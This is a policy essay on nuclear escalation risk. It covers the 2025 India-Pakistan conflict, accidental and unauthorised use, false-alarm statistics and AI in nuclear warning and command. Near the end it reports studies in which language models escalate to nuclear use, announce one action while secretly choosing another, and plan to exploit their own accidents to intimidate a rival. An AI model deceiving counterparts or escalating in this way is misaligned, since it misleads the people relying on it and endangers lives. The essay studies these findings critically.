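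On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, avoiding Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. Both sides then used drones, and India attacked Pakistani air defence radars. Early on 10 May India struck at least eleven military sites, including air bases. One of these bases, Nur Khan, is close to Islamabad and little more than a kilometre from the offices of Pakistan's nuclear planners, the Strategic Plans Division. The two countries agreed a ceasefire later that day.

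The political scientist Barry Posen explained in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) how a conventional war could become nuclear without either government intending it. Air forces attack radars and air defences to protect their own pilots, but those systems also protect nuclear weapons and help a government detect incoming attacks. A state that loses them may not be able to tell a conventional campaign from the start of a disarming strike. The attacker's leaders may not realise how threatening their operations look.

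Several events in May 2025 fit Posen's account. Clary notes that every radar India destroyed made it easier for Indian aircraft to do more damage later. Pakistan denied its first drone attacks, so many Pakistanis saw India's reply as fresh aggression. Shortly before India struck Nur Khan, Pakistan's military spokesman announced an Indian missile attack, but there is no evidence that it happened. Clary thinks Pakistan may have wanted an excuse for its own attack, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian strike. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, he warned that the Nur Khan strike may have seemed more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended.

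The conflict can also be read in a more reassuring way. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, examined five crises, including this one, and found no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. Pakistan does not keep its weapons ready to fire, so it would have to take several steps before using them. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the system well but also has reason to present it as responsible.

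Other evidence supports them. Clary found fewer open nuclear signals than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the National Command Authority and then cancelled it. A rumour spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, but Clary found almost no evidence for it, and the Indian air force denied it. *Threat of nuclear war brought India and Pakistan back from the brink* (Marshall, 2025) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's statement that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly told the Council on Foreign Relations that nuclear weapons make people think carefully, and that neither side wants to break the taboo against using them.

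Yusuf and Zeb also describe Pakistan's response in 2019, when Indian aircraft struck inside the country at night. Pakistani leaders believed that aircraft of that type could carry nuclear weapons, but they waited until daylight to see what India had hit. They evidently did not assume the worst, even though they had little information.

The more worrying reading is that the two countries needed outside help to stop. On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, before India's largest strikes, he telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi because new intelligence had alarmed Washington. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. Clary suggests it may have shown preparations to fire conventional missiles or a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, but he has no direct evidence for either. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire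 Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports that American officials grew especially concerned after the strike on Nur Khan. India, however, maintains that it negotiated the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

Pakistan has come to depend on such intervention. Yusuf and Zeb find that Pakistan aimed its nuclear hints in past crises largely at Washington, to persuade the Americans to restrain India. The hints can work only if the Americans respond in time and India does not mistake them for preparations to attack.

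The reassuring reading fits most of the evidence, but the conflict was a weak test of use-or-lose pressure because India did not come close to disarming Pakistan. It sent no army across the border, and the air bases it hit suffered only limited damage. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, then head of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, said that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. India's strikes fell far short of the first two conditions. India had also suspended the treaty that shares the Indus rivers, which could eventually threaten Pakistan's economy, but not within the four days of the conflict.

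Pakistan's separate storage also made the test easier. If the same strikes had destroyed nuclear warheads, its leaders would have had to decide within minutes whether India had meant to destroy them and whether it would attack the remaining warheads next.

The next crisis may begin under worse conditions. Safehouse Briefing's *On the Horizon* (2026) suggests that India and Pakistan probably drew opposite lessons from the conflict. India may be more confident that it can punish Pakistan without causing a nuclear war, while Pakistan may conclude that India needs to see the nuclear risk earlier. If both act on these lessons, India will strike harder and Pakistan will show its readiness sooner. Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026) also treats the rival accounts of the conflict as important for what could happen next.

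### Why leaders have held back

Sceptics can point to a long record of restraint. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but did not attack it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They also did not want another war or to look like the aggressor. Such concerns add to F. If they are strong enough, F/A can exceed 1 even when a leader expects no retaliation.

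This case is better evidence about preventive attack than about pre-emption. Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders did not have to fear a Soviet nuclear strike. Their restraint shows that a large, temporary advantage need not lead to an attack. It is much weaker evidence of what a president would do if told that enemy missiles were about to launch and that software had located all of them.

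There have also been few relevant crises. Yusuf and Zeb count six militarised crises between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and none led to nuclear use. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six ended without it. Ludvik's record of great powers that considered disarming a small nuclear state but never did is also too short to rule out a substantial risk.

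Leaders have shown less restraint towards rivals that did not yet have a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. A leader who believed that AI had found every weapon in a small arsenal might fear it almost as little.

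## How do they affect accidental and unauthorised use?

A nuclear weapon could also go off without any leader deciding to strike first. A technician could damage a warhead, a crew could fire a missile by mistake, an officer could launch without permission, or a government could retaliate for an attack that never happened. Each step that protects a small arsenal from a disarming strike removes a barrier against at least one of these events.

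| Event | Main barrier | What weakens it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead accident | Distance between the warhead and fuel, traffic and repair work | Mating, and to a lesser extent co-location | Titan II explosion, 1980 |
| Accidental missile launch | The missile has no warhead on it | Mating | India's missile into Pakistan, 2022 |
| Unauthorised use | Several units must cooperate, and the leader keeps the codes | Mating, and pre-delegation if the codes go with it | Misplaced American warheads, 2007 |
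| Deliberate launch on false information | Time to check, and a leader who can refuse | Launch on warning and pre-delegation | Soviet false alarm, 1983 |

Pre-delegation makes the last two rows harder to tell apart. An officer who launches because he wrongly believes an enemy has destroyed the capital may be following his orders exactly, in which case the launch is both authorised and mistaken.

### Warhead accidents

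On 18 September 1980 a repairman dropped a heavy socket in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It fell more than 20 metres and punctured one of the missile's fuel tanks. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

The Titan accident involved a nuclear weapon only because the warhead was already on the missile. The explosion could not have reached a warhead stored in a bunker several kilometres away. Once a state mounts its warheads on missiles, any fuel leak, fire or road crash involving a launcher can become a warhead accident. Solid-fuel missiles avoid the kind of leak that destroyed the Titan, but they can still burn. Accidents have led even a rich nuclear power to give up some readiness. The United States stopped routinely flying nuclear-armed bombers in 1968, after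 crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium.

The Arkansas warhead had safety features that worked. American designers could draw on a programme of nuclear tests that eventually numbered more than a thousand. North Korea has carried out six, so its engineers have had far fewer chances to learn how their warheads behave. Outsiders do not know how safe those warheads would be in a fire.

### A missile fired by mistake

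On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not fire back. According to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022), the missile crashed near the city of Mian Channu without killing anyone.

India first blamed the accidental firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 the Indian air force dismissed three officers who it said had departed from standard procedures, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publication Janes. According to a later court filing, described in The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the commander of a convoy due to move as part of an inspection had not made sure that crews disconnected the "combat connectors" of the missiles loaded on a mobile launcher.

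The missile therefore launched while its crew was preparing for the kind of road movement that helps launchers survive. Practising dispersal shortens the dangerous hours at the start of a crisis, but it also gives crews more chances to make this mistake. The result is an embarrassing crash if warheads are stored separately, but if the missile carried a live nuclear warhead, the outcome would depend on the warhead's own locks and arming sensors.

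An accidental launch can also give the other side false information. India took 48 hours to confirm that it had accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. The two countries have agreed to notify each other of missile tests, but the agreement covers only ballistic missiles, and an accidental launch can't be announced in advance. Kimball points out that the launch came at a relatively calm time. In May 2025 India was firing the same kind of missile at Pakistani air bases, and a stray one would have looked like part of the attack. India's government told a court in 2023 that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

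Even a prompt explanation might not have helped. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, rules out an accidental launch and thinks India most likely fired the missile deliberately. The court filing makes an accident more plausible than Kazmi allows, but a Pakistani officer in a crisis would have had only the word of a government with an obvious reason to lie.

### Losing control of a weapon

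In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, believing that the warheads were dummies. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana, where it stood for hours more before anyone noticed the mistake. The US Air Force had lost track of the warheads for about 36 hours.

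In the Minot incident, nobody tried to use or steal the nuclear-armed missiles, and the bomber's crew had no authority to fire them. But the usual barrier to unauthorised use is that the people with the missiles have no warheads, and at Minot that barrier was removed by accident. The mistake was possible because the warheads were already on missiles that looked much like unarmed ones. A state that keeps its warheads in a separate bunker can still miscount them, but a missile crew is much less likely to take one by accident.

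The Soviet submarine B-59 may have come close to unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. On 27 October 1962, American warships near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, until a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of this account. If Orlov was right, the decision not to fire depended on the judgement of a few exhausted men. A country that sends nuclear-armed submarines to sea accepts some risk of this kind.

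### Sagan and the failure of organisations

Several people at Minot should have caught the mistake, but each check failed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford and co-editor of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, has spent much of his career explaining why such checks fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he compared two theories. According to one, organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from their mistakes. According to the other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in unforeseen ways and there is little time to stop a fault from spreading.

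Sagan found that the American nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better than he had expected. In one of his cases, an alarm meant to make the weapons safer created a danger that nobody had planned for. In October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

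Sagan argued in later work that backups can also make people careless. If three crews must inspect a missile, each may assume that the others will do it properly. Organisations may then hide what went wrong to protect their reputations, so the next crew does not learn from it.

Kenneth Waltz replied that small arsenals are simpler and so easier to control. Sagan answered that new nuclear states often have secretive programmes that discourage criticism, and nearby enemies that leave their forces very little time to react. Waltz's point is reasonable for a state with 60 warheads in three guarded bunkers. It is much weaker once that state spreads the warheads over dozens of launchers and authorises several officers to fire them, because the arsenal is no longer simple.

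### Why near misses do not give a rate

The historical record cannot show how much each of these changes raises the yearly chance of accidental or unauthorised use. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in either way in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk were the same and independent each year, it could be as high as 3.6% a year and there would still be a 5% chance of no such use in that time. India and Pakistan have openly had nuclear weapons for only 28 years, so the same calculation gives them an upper limit of about 10% a year. The record is also consistent with a true risk thousands of times lower.

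Counting near misses is not enough to estimate the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, because we also need to know how likely each one was to end in an explosion. If there have been 20 near misses and each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in an explosion, we would expect one explosion by now. If the chance was 1 in 20,000, we would expect a thousandth of one. The cases rarely show which figure is closer. At Damascus, the warhead's safety features may have been nowhere near failing, or they may have held only by luck.

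The list of cases is also a poor sample. The United States has released far more records than Pakistan or North Korea, so it appears to have had more accidents. A state that reports none may be careful or secretive. Older cases involved different equipment and postures. We can learn little from Pakistan's years of separate storage about how safely its crews would handle armed missiles.

Past incidents are better evidence of how barriers fail than of how much risk mating adds. At Minot, several checks failed together, and in the BrahMos case, a road move caused a launch. Both cases support a judgement that mating warheads to missiles adds risk.

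### What an alarm is worth

In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. An article by Erin Dumbacher in Foreign Affairs, retold in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, credits Petrov's judgement with avoiding a possible Soviet counterattack.

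Petrov's doubt made mathematical sense, because even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are very rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on a given day in a tense period, and the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. In a million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

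The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| As above | 9% |
| The system detects 99.9% of attacks instead of 99% | 9% |
| False alarms fall tenfold, to 0.01% | 50% |
| The chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100 | 91% |
| A second, fully independent sensor also gives an alarm | 99% |
| The same, but a tenth of false alarms affect both sensors | 50% |

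Reducing false alarms or adding an independent sensor does a great deal to prevent accidental use, but detecting more attacks makes little difference. Launch on warning relies on both satellites and radars because a second, independent sensor is so useful.

A tenfold cut in false alarms might, however, reduce mistaken launches by less than a factor of ten, because officers would have more reason to believe the alarms that remained. The original system would produce a false alarm about once in three years, and the better one about once in 27 years. If officers launched on 1% of false alarms with the original system and 10% with the better one, mistaken launches would be equally frequent.

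How officers interpret an alarm depends as much on how likely they already thought an attack was as on the sensors. An alarm that would probably be false in ordinary times is probably real if war already seems likely. A state that fears AI has exposed its arsenal will start with a higher estimate of the chance of attack, so it is more likely to act on a false alarm, even with the same equipment.

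The same calculation applies to pre-delegation. An officer who may fire after losing contact with the capital treats radio silence as an alarm. If the chance of an attack on any given day is again 1 in 10,000, and the radio fails for ordinary reasons on 1% of days, then only about 1% of silences are caused by an attack. It is much safer to also require a confirmed nuclear explosion, as the Soviet Perimeter system did.

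### How AI could improve or damage warning

Better software could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Northrop Grumman project for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that American developers hope to filter out errors such as solar reflections, which apparently caused the 1983 alarm.

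Recognising a launch is easier than knowing what it means. A test, a satellite launch and the start of a war can look alike in the first minute, and Agahi notes that software may lack the political context to tell them apart. Petrov doubted the warning he received partly because he expected an American first strike to involve more than five missiles. A program trained only to recognise rocket flames would have had no basis for that judgement.

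An adversary could also deceive the software or the people using it. Dumbacher warns that a convincing fake video could persuade a leader that a rival was about to strike. In the table, raising the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 increased the probability that an alarm was real from 9% to 91%. A fake video could raise a leader's estimate in the same way without tampering with any sensors, though it would have to appear at about the same time as a false alarm and get past intelligence staff.

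Combining data from many sensors may be dangerous if one program interprets it all. A fault in a program that interprets both satellite and radar data can affect both, so two alarms may be little better evidence of an attack than one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that large AI models are hard to inspect, so hidden weaknesses could spread unnoticed.

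People may also trust the software too much. Hays compares the danger to the case of the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacker. The crew got information quickly from the ship's computers but had little time to question it. If AI detects a missile two minutes sooner, a leader can use that time to check the alarm, but military planners could instead use it to demand a faster launch. Hays therefore recommends putting resilience ahead of speed, and notes that the coded locks on American weapons slow a launch by design.

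False alarms could multiply if governments try to predict launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article from June 2026, reports that the US military is bringing AI into "left of launch" systems, which look for signs that an enemy is about to fire and could help to stop the launch. Launch preparations and exercises often look the same, and exercises are far more common, so a program's warnings would not be very credible unless its false alarm rate was very low. If a government attacked missiles that were only part of an exercise, it might start the war it was trying to prevent.

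### AI in nuclear command today

Hays traces automation in nuclear warning systems to American computers that processed radar data in the 1950s and satellites that automatically recognised the heat of missiles by the 1970s. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that the AI now entering these systems is mostly narrow, meaning built for one task. Warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and pass the result to people to confirm. Planners have preferred rule-based software because the same input always gives the same output.

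Other tools support this work. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that defends North American airspace. They also list software that predicts equipment failures. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* also lists cybersecurity for nuclear command networks. Agahi reports that in 2026 a Pentagon innovation office announced plans for software to connect satellite, radar and intelligence data.

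According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command. Under a defence law for the 2025 financial year, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out a president's order. But the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2025 that his forces would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". A person can control the final decision and still depend heavily on software for what he knows about an attack.

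Much less is public about the smaller nuclear powers. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear states, including China, India and Pakistan, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel have not.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two experiments in 2026 tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, respond to nuclear crises. The experiments matter because officials may ask such models to summarise intelligence, suggest options or play an enemy in a war game. Neither includes a proposal to let the models decide on nuclear use.

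In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

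At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and players threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once.

The other two resulted from accidents built into the game. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps more than intended, and only the side responsible was told that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. The closer a player's chosen action was to the top of the escalation ladder, the smaller the accident needed to cause all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and some models planned to exploit their own accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that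 an accident might make its rival think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

Time pressure also seemed to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne's scoring probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and losing enough territory ended the game. A real leader who used nuclear weapons would lose cities, not just points. The percentages for individual models are also rough because there were only 21 games.

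Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned crisis escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of options, which produced about 380,000 answers.

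In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Repeated decisions explain part of the gap between the two results. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, about 48% of 16-turn games would include at least one use. Payne's scoring and storylines may explain much of the rest of the gap.

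The models' inconsistency is the more practical finding for anyone thinking of using them as advisers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options changed. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

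Neither experiment measures what governments would do. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and the fixed options they offered left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But if American analysts used such a model to play Kim Jong Un in a war game, they might come to think a North Korean launch was more likely than their other evidence suggested, which would make them more likely to believe a false alarm.
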